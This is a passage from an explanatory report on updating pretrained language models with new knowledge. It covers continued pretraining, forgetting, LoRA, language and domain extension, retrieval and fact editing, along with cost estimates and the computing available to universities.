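Both of these studies trained their own starting models. Öncel, Ali and colleagues (2026), in *Time-Incremental Continued Pretraining of LLMs*, instead took six models that anyone can download and updated them on a single machine with eight H200 chips, which many university departments could rent. The models were OLMo 2 (1 and 7 billion weights), Llama 3.2 (1 and 3 billion), Llama 3.1 (8 billion) and Google's Gemma 3 (1 billion).

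The new text came from FineWeb-Edu, a collection of web pages filtered for educational value. Öncel and colleagues used only crawls made after each model's knowledge cutoff, from March 2024 (August 2024 for Gemma) to June 2025. They made a strictly filtered set of 6 billion tokens and a more loosely filtered one of 40 billion. They tested the models on Daily Oracle, a set of true/false and multiple-choice questions generated from daily news, and divided the questions into those from before and after each model's cutoff. They scored the models by macro-F1, which runs from 0 to 1 and averages over the possible answers, so a model can't do well by always picking the most common one.

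Five of the six models improved on events after the cutoff, and the average change was +0.043. OLMo 2 7B gained the most (0.09), followed by Gemma 3 (0.07), while Llama 3.2 1B got slightly worse. Scores on events before the cutoff also rose for five of the six, by 0.027 on average.

These gains are small. Llama 3.1 8B, for example, scored 0.74 on true/false questions about events before its cutoff and 0.63 on those about later events. Its best update raised the later score to 0.65, so most of the gap remained. Chance also plays some part. Öncel and colleagues report the best result from the two to nine learning rates they tried for each model, and when they trained two of the models a second time, the scores on later events moved by 0.012 and 0.015. But three Qwen models also improved, on both older and newer events, without any search over learning rates.

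Some of the improvement probably came from something other than new knowledge. Averaged over the six models, accuracy on true/false questions rose by 5.4 percentage points for events before the cutoff and by 4.6 points for events after it. If the models were mainly learning about recent events, the second number should be larger. It was larger on multiple-choice questions, where accuracy rose by 0.5 points for events before the cutoff and 4.1 points for events after it. Öncel and colleagues also wrote questions from pages published after their newest training text. The models improved on those by 0.028 on average, though they couldn't have read about the events. They may have picked up useful background or just become better at answering this type of question.

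The multiple-choice results are the better evidence that the models learned something about the new period, and the gain appears to be a few percentage points. The updated models' advantage also grew as the questions approached the present, which is consistent with such learning. FineWeb-Edu favours pages that explain a topic, and only about 1% of the Daily Oracle questions came from articles in the 6-billion-token set. A group that cared about current events would presumably train on more news, which might produce a larger gain.

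More text of the same kind didn't help much. For Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 3, the 40-billion-token set gave about the same result as the 6-billion-token set. Only OLMo 2 1B did better with the larger set (0.51 instead of 0.49). Training Gemma on the smaller set seven times added almost nothing. In the two models that Öncel and colleagues followed through training, performance levelled off within the first third of the run.

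### What the models forgot

General ability barely changed. Across thirteen standard tests of reasoning, reading and knowledge, every model's average stayed within 0.01 of its starting value. The largest drop on any one test was 0.06, on CommonsenseQA, a test of everyday reasoning. The OLMo 2 models, which had learned a lot about recent news, lost the most on that test.

Averages hide a good deal of movement, however. On true/false questions about events before the cutoff, OLMo 2 7B went from wrong to right on 26.0% of the questions and from right to wrong on 9.3%. Over 191 combinations of model, settings and data, the two rates rose together, with a best fit of

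$$\text{forgotten} = 0.60 \times \text{acquired} + 0.025$$

For every 10 answers a model gained, it lost about 6 that it used to get right. None of the settings produced large gains without substantial losses. Öncel and colleagues attribute the losses to many facts sharing the same weights in a network, so that a training step that stores one fact disturbs others.

Some of the lost answers were probably guesses that happened to change, since OLMo 2 7B initially got only 62% of the older true/false questions right, and guessing would get about half. The multiple-choice answers changed less and are a better guide to real loss. On those questions, OLMo 2 7B lost 5.7% of its answers about older events and gained 7.8%. Some apparent forgetting can also be reversed. Hou and colleagues describe work by Zheng and colleagues in which models that seemed to forget during later fine-tuning recovered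 part of the loss, because they still had the knowledge but had stopped applying it to the task.

Öncel and colleagues added no replay, yet their models fared far better than those Ibrahim and colleagues trained without it. This is probably because their updates were about fifty times smaller, most used much lower learning rates, and the new crawls contained a lot of old material. Of the web addresses in those crawls, 60–70% had appeared in earlier ones, so the models were getting a form of unplanned replay. Unplanned replay may not be enough over many rounds of updates. The monthly crawls in TiC-LM also revisited old pages, and the models trained on them without deliberate replay still forgot a lot after a few years.

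The best learning rate depends on the goal. Öncel and colleagues tried nine peak rates on Gemma 3. Its score on news questions was highest at 3 × 10⁻⁵ and fell sharply at 3 × 10⁻⁴, but its average on the general tests was still rising at that higher rate. A group has to decide which kind of performance it wants and test learning rates against that.

### LoRA

Low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, is a way to train a model without changing its original weights. For each large table of weights $W$, the group freezes $W$ and trains two thin tables $A$ and $B$ whose product is added to it:

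$$W' = W + s\,BA$$

Here $s$ is a fixed scale. If $W$ is a 4,096 × 4,096 matrix, it has about 16.8 million weights. With a rank of 128, $B$ has 128 columns and $A$ has 128 rows, and together they have about 1 million weights.

In Gemma 3, LoRA did about as well as full training once the rank was high enough. In Llama 3.2 3B, ranks of 128 and 256 reached 0.525 and 0.534 on events after the cutoff, compared with 0.540 for full training and 0.484 for the original model. LoRA saved a lot of memory, because training normally stores several extra numbers for every weight it changes. It did not save time, because the chips still have to run every token forwards through the whole frozen model and carry the error back through it. LoRA lets a group update a model on fewer or smaller chips, but doesn't reduce the chip-hours much. The group can also undo an update by removing $A$ and $B$.

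### What an update costs

The cost formula from the previous section applies to updates too. If a share $\alpha$ of the training text is replay, a model with $N$ weights needs

$$C \approx \frac{6N D_{\text{new}}}{1-\alpha}$$

Continuing to pretrain a model with $N$ weights on $D_{\text{new}}$ new tokens, without replaying old data, takes about $6ND_{\text{new}}$ FLOP. For Run A's model, with 7 billion weights and 6 billion new tokens, this comes to 2.5 × 10²⁰ FLOP. At 35% utilisation, that takes about 200 GPU-hours, which cost $400 at $2 an hour. Eight GPUs would finish in about 25 hours. Retraining from scratch would cost $270,000, nearly 700 times as much.

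Realistic additions to this estimate don't change the conclusion. Trying nine learning rates raises the cost to about $3,600. One run on the larger set of 40 billion tokens would cost about $2,700 and take a week on eight chips. Replay at 25% raises the cost of an update by a third, and replay at 50% doubles it. *Revisiting Replay and Gradient Alignment for Continual Pre-Training of Large Language Models* (2025) found that, for models of up to 6 billion weights, replaying 25% was a better use of computing than spending the same amount on a bigger model, but going up to 50% was not. *Beyond Static Models* (Chen, Sun and colleagues, 2026) notes that replay also takes storage and that keeping old data creates privacy problems. Replay is only possible with access to the old data, which many developers don't release.

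The $270,000, though, pays for a model trained on all the text together, with whatever improvements in method the group has found since the last run, while the $400 pays for a gain of a few percentage points on questions about recent events.

Continued pretraining also produces only a base model, so the group must then repeat the post-training, which can take far more computing than the update. Post-training the 32-billion-weight Olmo 3 reasoning model took nearly 100,000 GPU-hours, whereas updating a base model of that size on 6 billion tokens would take about 920. Simpler post-training takes much less computing. Öncel and colleagues put OLMo 2 7B and Llama 3.1 8B through instruction tuning and then preference tuning, which trains a model to favour the better of two answers, on the same eight-chip machine. Both models retained the new knowledge after instruction tuning. Preference tuning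 then helped OLMo 2 slightly and hurt Llama slightly, but two models are too few to explain the difference.

### Whether a model can go on learning

The Llama models gained less than the others, and Öncel and colleagues suspect this is because they had already trained on so many tokens. Gemma 3 had trained on about 2 trillion and OLMo 2 on about 4 trillion, compared with up to 9 trillion for Llama 3.2 and 15 trillion for Llama 3.1. The rank correlation between a model's gain and its training tokens per weight was −0.63. With only six models, this could easily be chance, and the model families also differ in data and design.

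Continued pretraining may eventually reduce a model's ability to learn new things. This is called loss of plasticity, and it is different from forgetting. In *Can Scale Save Us From Plasticity Loss in Large Language Models?*, Hernandez-Garcia, Figliolia and Millidge (2026) trained small models on eight languages in rotation, 5 billion tokens at a time. After each full rotation, they copied each model and measured how quickly the copy learned Vietnamese. At first the extra training helped or made little difference, but eventually every model learned Vietnamese more slowly. Three models trained on all eight languages mixed together also lost plasticity, so sudden changes of language were not the only cause.

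Larger models lasted longer. The number of 5-billion-token blocks before the decline began was roughly

$$T = 1.3\times10^{-5}\,P^{0.83}$$

where $P$ is the number of weights, leaving out the table that turns tokens into numbers. For 7 billion weights this predicts a decline after about 9 trillion tokens. Run A's model has seen 4 trillion, so it could take more than 800 updates of 6 billion tokens before reaching that point. The largest model in the experiment had only 314 million weights, however, so the prediction is a long extrapolation. It also fits the results of Öncel and colleagues poorly. OLMo 2 1B should have passed its limit at around 2 trillion tokens, but it gained more from its update than Llama 3.1 8B did. The measured effects were fairly small in any case, and a model that has begun to lose plasticity can still learn.

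Long pretraining can also make a model more fragile. In *Overtrained Language Models Are Harder to Fine-Tune*, Springer, Goyal and colleagues (2025) applied the same instruction tuning to checkpoints from different points in OLMo 1B's pretraining. The base model kept improving up to 3 trillion tokens. But after tuning, the version trained on 3 trillion tokens did over 2% worse on several standard tests than the version trained on 2.3 trillion. When they added the same amount of random noise to the weights of smaller models at different stages, the noise did more damage the longer a model had trained. They did not see the problem in a 7-billion-weight model trained on up to 3 trillion tokens.

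This matters for updates mostly because each one has to be followed by post-training. A series of updates could keep improving the base model while making the finished assistant worse, so a group should test the model after post-training as well as before. Öncel and colleagues list it as an open question whether the gains from repeated updates add up or level off. The TiC-LM results are more encouraging about the number of updates, but the model was small and was trained on only 440 billion tokens in total.

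### Preparing a model for later updates

The original developer can make later updates easier. Ibrahim and colleagues suggest holding the learning rate constant and fairly high, and lowering it only when someone needs a finished model. The developer saves a checkpoint just before lowering the rate and later resumes training from it, which avoids the forgetting that re-warming causes. An outside group can do the same only if the developer publishes that checkpoint.

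The order of the training text may matter too. Zhao and Zhu (2026), in *Specialists Learn Faster*, invented biographies of at least 25,000 people whose employers, cities and other details changed between 2000 and 2024. They trained some models on each person's records in date order and others on the same records shuffled. When they then taught the models one new fact at a time, those trained in date order needed 27–58% fewer steps. Zhao and Zhu attribute most of the difference to larger gradients at the start of an update, which moved the model towards the new answer faster.

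Those models were poor at questions about earlier years, since each period had overwritten the one before. Shuffling the older records and ordering only the most recent ones largely solved this. The resulting model answered questions about both periods well and still needed 16–44% fewer steps than a fully shuffled one. These models had at most 682 million weights and learned from very regular sentences, so it is unclear how much of the benefit would carry over to billions of tokens of ordinary web text. Zhao and Zhu got a smaller benefit in a real model, Gemma 2 9B, by giving it a short extra stage of ordered training. The original Gemma needed 1.3 times as many steps per new fact as the version with the extra training. This suggests that outside groups could get some of the benefit without pretraining a model themselves.

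### Why developers still start again

Some changes are hard to make by continuing pretraining. The weights fit one design, so if a developer changes the number or width of the layers, most of the old weights have no obvious place in the new model. One partial solution is LLaMA Pro, which Ibrahim and colleagues describe. It adds new weights to an existing model and trains only those, but the expanded model keeps most of its old design.

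The tokenizer, the program that divides text into tokens, causes a similar problem. A model has a row of weights for every token in its vocabulary, and a new tokenizer would match many of those rows to the wrong pieces of text. The TiC-LM team kept the tokenizer fixed, as did Ibrahim and colleagues, who warn that an old tokenizer may limit a model's performance as the new text becomes less like the text the tokenizer was designed for.

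Better methods are probably the strongest reason to retrain from scratch. Ho's best guess was that the computing needed for a given level of ability falls tenfold each year. At that rate, training a model as good as Run A's from scratch would cost $27,000 after one year and $2,700 after two, the same as a single 40-billion-token update. At the low end of Ho's range, where the cost halves each year, it would still be $67,500 after two years. Small groups may benefit less from these improvements, and they would have to learn the new methods first. The choice is easier for frontier companies because they usually want a more capable model, and training one also brings in newer facts.

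It is hard to establish how often the large developers retrain from scratch. In 2024 Ibrahim and colleagues described full retraining as the routine response to new data, and a year later *Revisiting Replay and Gradient Alignment* called effective continual pretraining "less common in practice", but neither paper counted releases. In one large example of reuse, according to Ibrahim and colleagues, DeepSeek took a checkpoint of DeepSeek-V2 from before the learning rate had come down and trained it on another 6 trillion tokens, with 30% replay, to make it better at writing code. That is more text than Run A uses in total, so reusing the checkpoint saved DeepSeek part of the cost of a new model, but the update was still expensive.

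Outsiders have to guess from indirect signs how a closed model was updated. For example, Claude Fable 5.1 and 5.2 share a June 2026 cutoff, as one would expect if Anthropic had kept the base model and changed only the post-training, but a second pretraining run on the same data would look the same.

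## Adding a language, a field or single facts

Many groups want to add something narrower to a model than a year of web pages, such as a language, the vocabulary of a trade or a few hundred corrected facts. They can train the model further on specialised text, supply documents with each question, or alter selected weights to change a particular answer.

### Training on a new language

Extending a model to a new language works much like updating it with newer text, and replay matters for the same reason. The tokenizer adds a difficulty, because its designers pick tokens that are common in their own training text, so it cuts a language that was rare there into small fragments. Llama 2 had no token for 猫, the Japanese character for "cat", and represented it as three bytes. In *From Zero to Hero*, Arakelyan, Avetisyan and colleagues (2026) measured an average of 12.2 tokens per Armenian word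 in Llama 3.1 and 4.15 in Google's Gemma 4. Cost depends on the number of tokens, and the same Armenian page takes about three times as many in Llama 3.1 as in Gemma 4.

A group can add its own tokens. Each needs new rows of weights, often initialized to the average of the rows for the fragments that previously spelled the word.

Fujii, Nakamura and colleagues (*Continual Pre-Training for Cross-Lingual LLM Adaptation*, 2024) did this to build Swallow, a Japanese version of Llama 2 in three sizes. They added 11,176 tokens to the vocabulary, which cut the token length of their Japanese text by 56.2%, and trained on about 100 billion tokens, 90% of them Japanese. Training the version with 7 billion weights would take about 3,400 GPU-hours, or $6,700 at the prices used for Run A. The version with 70 billion would take ten times as much.

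Swallow's average on Japanese tests was about 7 points above Llama 2's at every size, and question answering improved most. The English average fell by 5.0 points in the smallest model and 2.3 in the largest. Swallow also scored 8.4 to 17.4 points higher than Japanese models of similar size that other developers had trained from scratch. Most of the gain came in the first 20 billion tokens, though scores were still rising at 100 billion.

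With the new tokens, Japanese text took less compute to process, but the model didn't get better at Japanese. When Fujii and colleagues trained Swallow without them, most scores were about the same, and summarisation was slightly better.

With less text, adding tokens can make a model worse. Arakelyan and colleagues trained a small Gemma model on 2 billion tokens. Its prediction error, in bits per byte of text, fell from 0.448 to 0.387 with the original vocabulary but rose to 0.628 with 8,000 added Armenian tokens. *Merge-Based Vocabulary Extension Stalls at the Pre-Tokenizer* (2026) reports that the original vocabulary also did better for two models trained on one gigabyte of Nepali, although for one of them the gap nearly closed after a correction to how the training marked the start of a text. In *Beyond Initialization Loss* (2026), a model with added Hindi tokens matched the unextended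 one after about 50 billion tokens of training (63.8 against 63.6 on a Hindi test). These experiments differ too much to give an exact threshold, but a group with only a few billion tokens should probably keep the original vocabulary. It can also pick a base model whose tokenizer already handles the language well, as Arakelyan and colleagues did for Armenian and the *Dicta-LM 3.0* (2026) team did for Hebrew.

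### What an extension costs

Dorkin, Purason and colleagues (2026) describe their computing in unusual detail in *EstLLM*. They trained Llama 3.1 8B on 47.9 billion tokens to improve its Estonian. About a quarter of the main mixture was Estonian, and the rest was English, code, mathematics and instructions. The other data substituted for replaying Llama's original training data, which Meta has not released, so the team had to guess at its composition.

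The run took 10,592 GPU-hours on AMD chips in the LUMI supercomputer. These chips are slower than H100s, and by the cost formula the same work would take about 1,800 H100-hours, or $3,700. All the project's experiments took roughly 100,000 GPU-hours, nearly four times the total for its two final runs (the other run adapted a different model, Apertus). At the same conversion rate, the whole project would cost about $35,000.

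Llama's average on Estonian tests rose from 54.0 to 69.5, while its English average fell from 76.9 to 75.4. Apertus was better at Estonian at the start but ended slightly lower, at 68.0. Training on the Estonian text a second and third time raised Llama's score only to 70.2 and 70.5, so the supply of good Estonian text probably limited the results more than computing power did.

Dorkin and colleagues also found a cheap way to reuse Meta's post-training. They subtracted the weights of Meta's base model from those of its finished assistant and added the difference to their own post-trained model:

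$$\theta_{\text{new}} = \theta_{\text{Estonian}} + (\theta_{\text{assistant}} - \theta_{\text{base}})$$

This raised the score on an Estonian instruction-following test from 51.7 to 61.4, while Meta's own assistant scored 38.0. It requires only arithmetic on the weights, but the developer must have released both versions.

Smaller efforts cost much less. According to *Sunflower* (2025), continued pretraining of a 32-billion-weight Qwen model on Ugandan languages took about 8 hours on eight H200 chips, or about $130 at $2 per GPU-hour. At 35% utilisation, that much compute can process only about 400 million tokens. Adapting a model to a field can cost more. *Vocabulary Customization for Efficient Domain-Specific LLM Deployment* (2025) describes how eBay added e-commerce tokens to a version of Llama 3.1 8B that it had already trained on e-commerce text. That took just under a day on 480 H100s,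 or up to $23,000 at the same rate.

### Better fluency, less knowledge

Training on a narrow range of text can improve a model's command of a language while damaging what it knows. Arakelyan and colleagues trained Gemma 4 E4B on 10 billion tokens, which would cost about $430 by the formula. When 75% of the text was Armenian news and the rest was English replay and code, the model predicted Armenian better, but its accuracy on Belebele, a reading-comprehension test with four options per question, fell from 61.9% to 40.7%. With a lower learning rate, it fell only to 55.0%. They then replaced some of the news, amounting to 6% of the whole mixture, with mathematics and science problems translated into Armenian, and accuracy rose to 71.6%.

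Every version had the same English replay, so replay alone did not protect the model. Arakelyan and colleagues can't tell whether the scientific content or the question-and-answer format helped, and they trained each version only once. But the drop and the recovery are both large, and an older Armenian model, HyGPT-10b, shows a similar pattern. It is more fluent than the Gemma 2 model it came from but scores 17.1 points lower on Belebele.

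### A Tamil model from scratch

Kumaresan, Madhusudhanan and Kezendirane (2026), in *அகரம் / Agaram 2.5B*, instead trained a model with 2.5 billion weights from random initialization. They used 50 billion tokens, 58% of them Tamil. The model's tokenizer uses 1.55 tokens per Tamil word, compared with 2.29 for Gemma 4 and 9.44 for Qwen2.5.

The pretraining run took 149 hours on eight H100s and cost about $4,765. The formula with 35% utilisation and $2 per GPU-hour gives only about $1,200. The team paid about $4 per GPU-hour, and utilisation works out at about 18%, so the estimates in this section are probably optimistic for small groups. The whole project cost about $13,900, including an earlier model with 1.5 billion weights but excluding electricity, the team's time and machines it already owned.

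For comparison, they adapted Google's Gemma 4 E4B assistant with LoRA on 144,076 conversations. An AI judge decided which replies to 50 everyday prompts were usable. The translation scores range from 0 to 100 and measure how closely the output matches a reference translation.

| | Agaram 2.5B | Adapted Gemma | Google's original |
|---|---|---|---|
| Translation into Tamil | 56.9 | 40.2 | 49.3 |
| Translation into English | 55.4 | 42.8 | 44.0 |
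| Usable chat replies, out of 50 | 25 | 34 | 23 |

Agaram was better than the adapted Gemma at translation but worse at conversation. The conversation result is uncertain (p = 0.064), since it rests on one judge and 50 prompts by one writer. An earlier version of Agaram was fine-tuned on largely the same conversations as the adapted Gemma. It also translated better than the adapted Gemma (54.3 into Tamil) and gave fewer usable replies (22, p = 0.029), so differences in fine-tuning data probably don't explain the whole pattern.

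Kumaresan and colleagues say the comparison does not isolate the cause, because the models also differ in architecture, in the amount and content of their pretraining data, and in the post-training Google had already done. The Armenian team continued pretraining on Armenian text, but Kumaresan and colleagues only fine-tuned Gemma on conversations, so their experiment doesn't show how good a Tamil Gemma could be.

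Agaram's main weakness is knowledge. It scored 28.4% on the Tamil version of Belebele, where guessing would get 25%, and in the chat test it called a two-bladed tool for cutting paper a "knife". Gemma 4 E4B scored 61.9% on the Armenian version before anyone adapted it. Google doesn't disclose how much text it used to train that model, but it trained the previous generation on 2 to 14 trillion tokens. Tamil text is scarce. Removing near-duplicates cut the estimated 65.5 billion tokens in the team's sources to 18.6 billion. A group that mainly wants a knowledgeable assistant would probably do better to adapt an existing model. Training from scratch gave this team an efficient tokenizer and a record of every document used in pretraining.

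### Retrieval

Retrieval gives a model new information without training it. A program first splits a collection of documents into passages, and a small model converts each passage into a list of numbers, called a vector, so that passages with similar meanings get similar vectors. When a user asks a question, the program converts it into a vector too, finds the passages with the closest vectors and places them before the question. The main model then predicts its answer from the passages and the question. With web search, a search engine finds the passages instead.

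The group can correct an answer by replacing a document, and the method works with models that companies offer only as a service. But the model has to read the passages again for every question. Reading takes a third as much computing per token as training. For a model with 7 billion weights and 3,000 retrieved tokens, the extra reading costs about $0.00007 per question at Run A's utilisation and hourly price. The $400 spent on the update described in the previous section would cover this reading for about 6 million questions. The full cost is higher, because the group also has to run the search, and the model writes its answer more slowly when the input is long. Users of a company's service pay its price per token instead. At an assumed $3 per million tokens, the extra reading would cost $0.009 per question.

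Retrieval doesn't change the weights, so the model loses the new information when retrieval is off. Retrieval also can't make up for a model's poor performance in Armenian, because the model still has to interpret the retrieved text. In Llama 3.1, 1,000 words of Armenian would take up about 12,200 tokens.

### Editing single facts

Model editing changes a few weights so that the model gives a new answer to one question. The best-known methods treat a table of weights $W$ inside the model as a kind of dictionary. A vector $k$ that represents the subject, such as "the men's World Cup holder", goes in, and a vector $Wk$ that carries facts about it comes out. The editor searches for a vector $v$ that would make the model say "Spain" and then changes $W$ so that $k$ produces $v$. In ROME, an early method, the new table is

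$$W' = W + \frac{(v - Wk)\,(C^{-1}k)^{\top}}{(C^{-1}k)^{\top}k}$$

Multiplying $W'$ by $k$ gives exactly $v$. The matrix $C$ summarises the vectors that ordinary text produces at that point in the model, and is used to keep the change small for other vectors. The search for $v$ usually takes a few dozen training steps on short prompts, so one edit takes seconds or minutes on a single chip.

Ren, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Parameter-Based Knowledge Editing in Large Language Models*, set out four tests for an edit. In the football example they would be:

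- Reliability: the model answers "Spain" to the question used for the edit.
- Generalisation: it also answers "Spain" when the user words the question differently.
- Locality: it still knows that France won in 2018.
- Portability: it can work out that Madrid is the capital of the current champions' country.

Many earlier studies did not test portability, which is whether editing a fact also changes the model's answers about what follows from it. Ren and colleagues varied the type of knowledge, the number of edits and the test, and found that a simple retrieval system beat every weight-editing method in every condition. Weight editing also damaged the models' general abilities.

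Their explanation is that a model's internal vectors vary a lot in some directions and hardly at all in others. If an edit shifts the vectors by $c_j$ in direction $j$, and $s_j$ is how much they normally vary in that direction, the relative disturbance is $|c_j|/s_j$. Even a small shift can therefore cause a large relative disturbance where $s_j$ is close to zero. In Llama 3.1 8B, the shift from a single edit often exceeded the normal variation in many directions. This shows that editing distorts the vectors, but Ren and colleagues don't claim that the most distorted directions carry important information, so the link to lost abilities is less certain.

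Even the reliability scores can mislead. *The Model Agreed, But Didn't Learn* (Gu, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tested three recent editing methods on Llama 3 8B. The most successful, AlphaEdit, scored 96% when the test supplied the earlier tokens of the correct answer as the model wrote, a common practice in this field, but 78% when the model had to write the whole answer itself. When given the old and new answers as options, the edited models often chose the old one. Similarly, Davidson and colleagues' fine-tuned models accepted both versions of a fact. Gu and colleagues also found that a passage supporting a false answer could easily override an edit.

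Edits tend to interfere with one another as they accumulate. *Evaluating Cultural Knowledge Editing in Vision-Language Models* (2026) tested models that read both images and text, and accuracy dropped sharply within 50 successive edits for every method. The method in *Beyond the Covariance Trap* (2026) scored 67.3% after 20 edits to Llama 3.1 8B and 59.2% after 40. Some newer methods keep working after many more edits. *HiEdit* (2026) shows examples in which its method answers correctly after 20,000 edits, while competing methods often lose early edits or produce broken text. These selected examples are weaker evidence than a score.

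How edits are applied may matter more than how many there are. *Rethinking Sequential Locate-Then-Edit* (2026) reports that 10,000 edits to Llama 3 8B still worked well when applied all together, while the leading methods did far worse when the same number were applied one after another. A group could therefore keep a list of its corrections and, whenever it adds to the list, apply all of them together to the original model.

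A model updates related facts more reliably when it learns each new fact from richer material. In *Edit Knowledge, Not Just Facts via Multi-Step Reasoning over Background Stories* (2026), researchers wrote a background story around each new fact and trained models on questions that take several steps of reasoning. These models did better on related facts than models edited by other methods, and they forgot little across five successive batches. The method is closer to ordinary training than to changing a single stored fact, and it requires a story and questions for every fact.

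### The three methods compared

| | Further training | Retrieval | Editing |
|---|---|---|---|
| What goes in | Hundreds of millions to 100 billion tokens of text | Passages chosen for each question | One new answer per fact |
| What changes | Potentially all the weights | Only the input | A few tables of weights |
| Cost | About $130 to $67,000 per run in the cases above | From a small fraction of a cent to about a cent per question | Seconds or minutes of one chip per fact |
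| Ceiling | The supply of good text, and losses elsewhere | What the model can find and understand | Related facts, and interference between edits |

If retrieval is this cheap and beats editing so consistently, a group might reasonably question repeating pretraining to update a model's knowledge. Documents can include this morning's news, users can check them, and the group can move them to a better model later, whereas edits and updates apply to only one set of weights. Öncel and colleagues gained only a few percentage points on recent events from continued pretraining. Chen and colleagues call full retraining impractical for frequent updates, and Hou and colleagues describe a wider shift towards keeping what a system learns in external memory and reusable skills. Running a search for every question might even solve the case of the outdated lead limit, where nothing prompted a check.

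This argument is largely right for facts that users ask about directly. It is weaker for knowledge that the model needs to search and reason well. A model may not search for a new term that was missing from its training data, and a few retrieved passages can't give it the broad knowledge of a field that comes from training on millions of pages. It is also unclear whether retrieval would have produced the Estonian model's gain in grammar, from 65.8% to 87.5%. Ren and colleagues compared retrieval with editing, not with a newly pretrained model, so their result doesn't show whether retrieval can replace further pretraining. Retrieval probably lets a group keep the same base model for longer, but the group still depends on someone to pretrain a more capable one.

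## How much computing universities have, and whether it is what holds them back

Further training, retrieval and editing all start from a pretrained model. A university can pretrain one itself only if its researchers can get enough chips for long enough and have the people to use them.

### What researchers have to work with

*$100K or 100 Days* (Khandelwal, Yun and colleagues, 2024) reports an April 2024 survey of 50 academic AI researchers at 35 institutions. A typical respondent could use one to eight GPUs for days at a time, and the better equipped could keep them for weeks. Of those surveyed, 85% had no budget for renting chips from a cloud provider, and 41% said their institution's cluster could not spread one job over several machines, which usually limits a run to about eight chips. Only 17% ran pretraining experiments with models of under 1 billion weights. These percentages are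 rough because the sample was small and recruited through word of mouth, Twitter and Slack.

A much larger dataset shows a similar pattern. For *The Role of Computing Resources in Publishing Foundation Model Research*, Hao, Huang and colleagues (2025) collected 5,889 papers on foundation models that eight leading conferences accepted between 2022 and 2024. They used a language model to extract the hardware details and surveyed 229 first authors. The median paper used four GPUs, but the mean was 46 because a few papers used very large numbers. Only 13.3% of the papers were about pretraining, and these used significantly more GPUs than papers about post-training or about running finished models.

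These counts are incomplete, because Hao and colleagues found the number of GPUs in only 16.5% of papers. The language model they used to extract the numbers missed some. In a check of 312 papers, it found a number in 116, while human readers found one in 172. The published numbers also tend to be too low. In 140 papers where the published number could be compared with the author's own account, 46% of authors had used more GPUs than the paper indicated and 15% had used fewer. Some of the extra GPUs were used for experiments that the authors left out.

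Chip counts also need to be adjusted for speed. Chen, Bao and colleagues (2026), in *More Computational Resources Do Not Ensure Higher Scholarly Impact*, multiplied the number of chips by their speed for papers at three language-processing conferences. The median rose from 91 trillion FLOP per second in 2020 to 1,248 trillion in 2025, which is the peak speed of four A100s, Nvidia chips one generation older than the H100 and about a third as fast. The sample includes company papers, and many more authors reported their hardware by 2025. This fourteenfold rise is fast, but the computing used for frontier language models grows about 3,000-fold in five years if it grows 5 times a year, as Epoch AI estimates.

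### How long the runs would take

Harvard's Kempner Institute has one of the largest academic clusters in the United States. The cluster has 1,144 Nvidia GPUs, including 384 H100s and 424 of the newer H200s, according to The Harvard Crimson's *Harvard Weighs $25 Million Investment to Double University-Wide AI Computing Capacity* (2026). Under the standard rules, one user can use up to 16 GPUs at once, and one account, which several users may share, can use up to 96.

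The table shows how long Run A (a model with 7 billion weights, about $270,000) and Run B (the size of Grok 4, about $800 million) would take on different numbers of chips. It assumes every chip is as fast as an H100 and runs at 35% utilisation, as in the earlier cost estimates.

| Chips | Example | Run A | Run B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | Median foundation-model paper | 3.8 years | 11,000 years |
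| 16 | One Kempner user | 351 days | 2,900 years |
| 96 | One Kempner account | 59 days | 480 years |
| 1,100 | Roughly the whole Kempner cluster | 5 days | 42 years |
| 200,000 | The cluster assumed for Run B | 40 minutes | 12 weeks |

The first row is too optimistic for most academics. The A100 was the most common chip in the papers that Hao and colleagues studied, and Run A would take about 12 years on four of them. Four chips couldn't hold a model the size of Grok 4 in memory, so the 11,000-year figure only illustrates how far short they fall.

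At Harvard, the allocation rules limit Run A more than the number of chips does. The whole cluster could finish the run in five days, but other people need it. An account with 96 GPUs would take two months for the final run alone. A group that also had to work out its own recipe, and needed 5.6 times as much computing in total as the final run, as the Olmo 3 project did, would use its full allowance for about 11 months.

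Harvard is considering a second cluster of roughly the same size, open to the whole university, for about $25 million, though that figure isn't final. Bernardo Sabatini, who co-directs the Kempner Institute, told The Harvard Crimson that the new cluster could roughly double Harvard's AI computing capacity and let researchers use large numbers of GPUs for months at a time. He said that kind of access was largely absent from academia. Run B would still take 21 years on both clusters together. Anthropic spends $25 million on computing in less than six hours, at the rate it reported for the third quarter of 2026.

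Buying chips makes sense for a university that can keep them in use. Renting 1,100 GPUs at $2 an hour costs about $19 million a year, so a $25 million purchase would pay for itself in about 16 months, before counting electricity and staff. Khandelwal and colleagues found that a machine with eight A100s cost less than $200,000 to buy and about $650,000 to reserve from Amazon for five years. *The Future of Artificial Intelligence and the Mathematical and Physical Sciences (AI+MPS)* (2025) calls cloud computing "prohibitively expensive" for leading-edge research, but useful when a group needs a lot of computing briefly. A single pretraining run fits that description, but most of the academics in the 2024 survey had no money for even one.

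### What four GPUs can do

Academics can pretrain models smaller than Run A's. Khandelwal and colleagues measured how long it would take to retrain several published models on the hardware their respondents had. Pythia-1B, which has 1 billion weights, originally took 64 GPUs three days, or 192 GPU-days. They estimated that four A100s could do the same training in 18 days, or 72 GPU-days.

The paper's estimates come from timing a few training steps on random data and multiplying up to the full number. This is reasonable for comparing hardware, but it leaves out time lost to crashes, queues and restarts. For Pythia-6.9B, which is close in size to Run A's model, the estimate is 32 days on eight H100s, while the cost formula gives about 52 days at 35% utilisation. Chips within one machine probably do waste less time waiting for each other, which may explain part of the gap, but 32 days looks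 like the best case.

Pythia models were trained on about 300 billion tokens, while Run A uses 4 trillion. This is the main reason the 7-billion-weight Pythia model takes a month or two to train on eight H100s, while Run A, with a model of the same size, takes nearly two years. A department can train a model of this size if it uses far less text, but the result will be much weaker than a current model. That may not matter for a controlled experiment on how pretraining works, but it matters a lot if the group wants to study abilities that only appear in stronger models or to produce a model that people will use.

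### A widening gap

Shu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Survey of HPC in US Research Institutions*, compared large computer systems at American universities, national laboratories and companies. They estimate that between 2020 and 2025 capacity grew by about 18% a year at universities, 43% at national facilities and 78% in industry. At these rates, capacity slightly more than doubled at universities over the five years, while it grew about sixfold at national facilities and 18-fold in industry.

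The order is believable, but the numbers are rough. Shu and colleagues compared the speeds of flagship national machines on 64-bit numbers with those of industrial machines on 16-bit and 8-bit numbers, on which a chip is many times faster. They also write that the national systems doubled in speed about every 18 months, which would be 59% a year, not 43%. Some universities are also greatly expanding their computing. Texas A&M is spending $45 million on a system with 760 GPUs of the H100's generation, which could complete Run A in just over a week.

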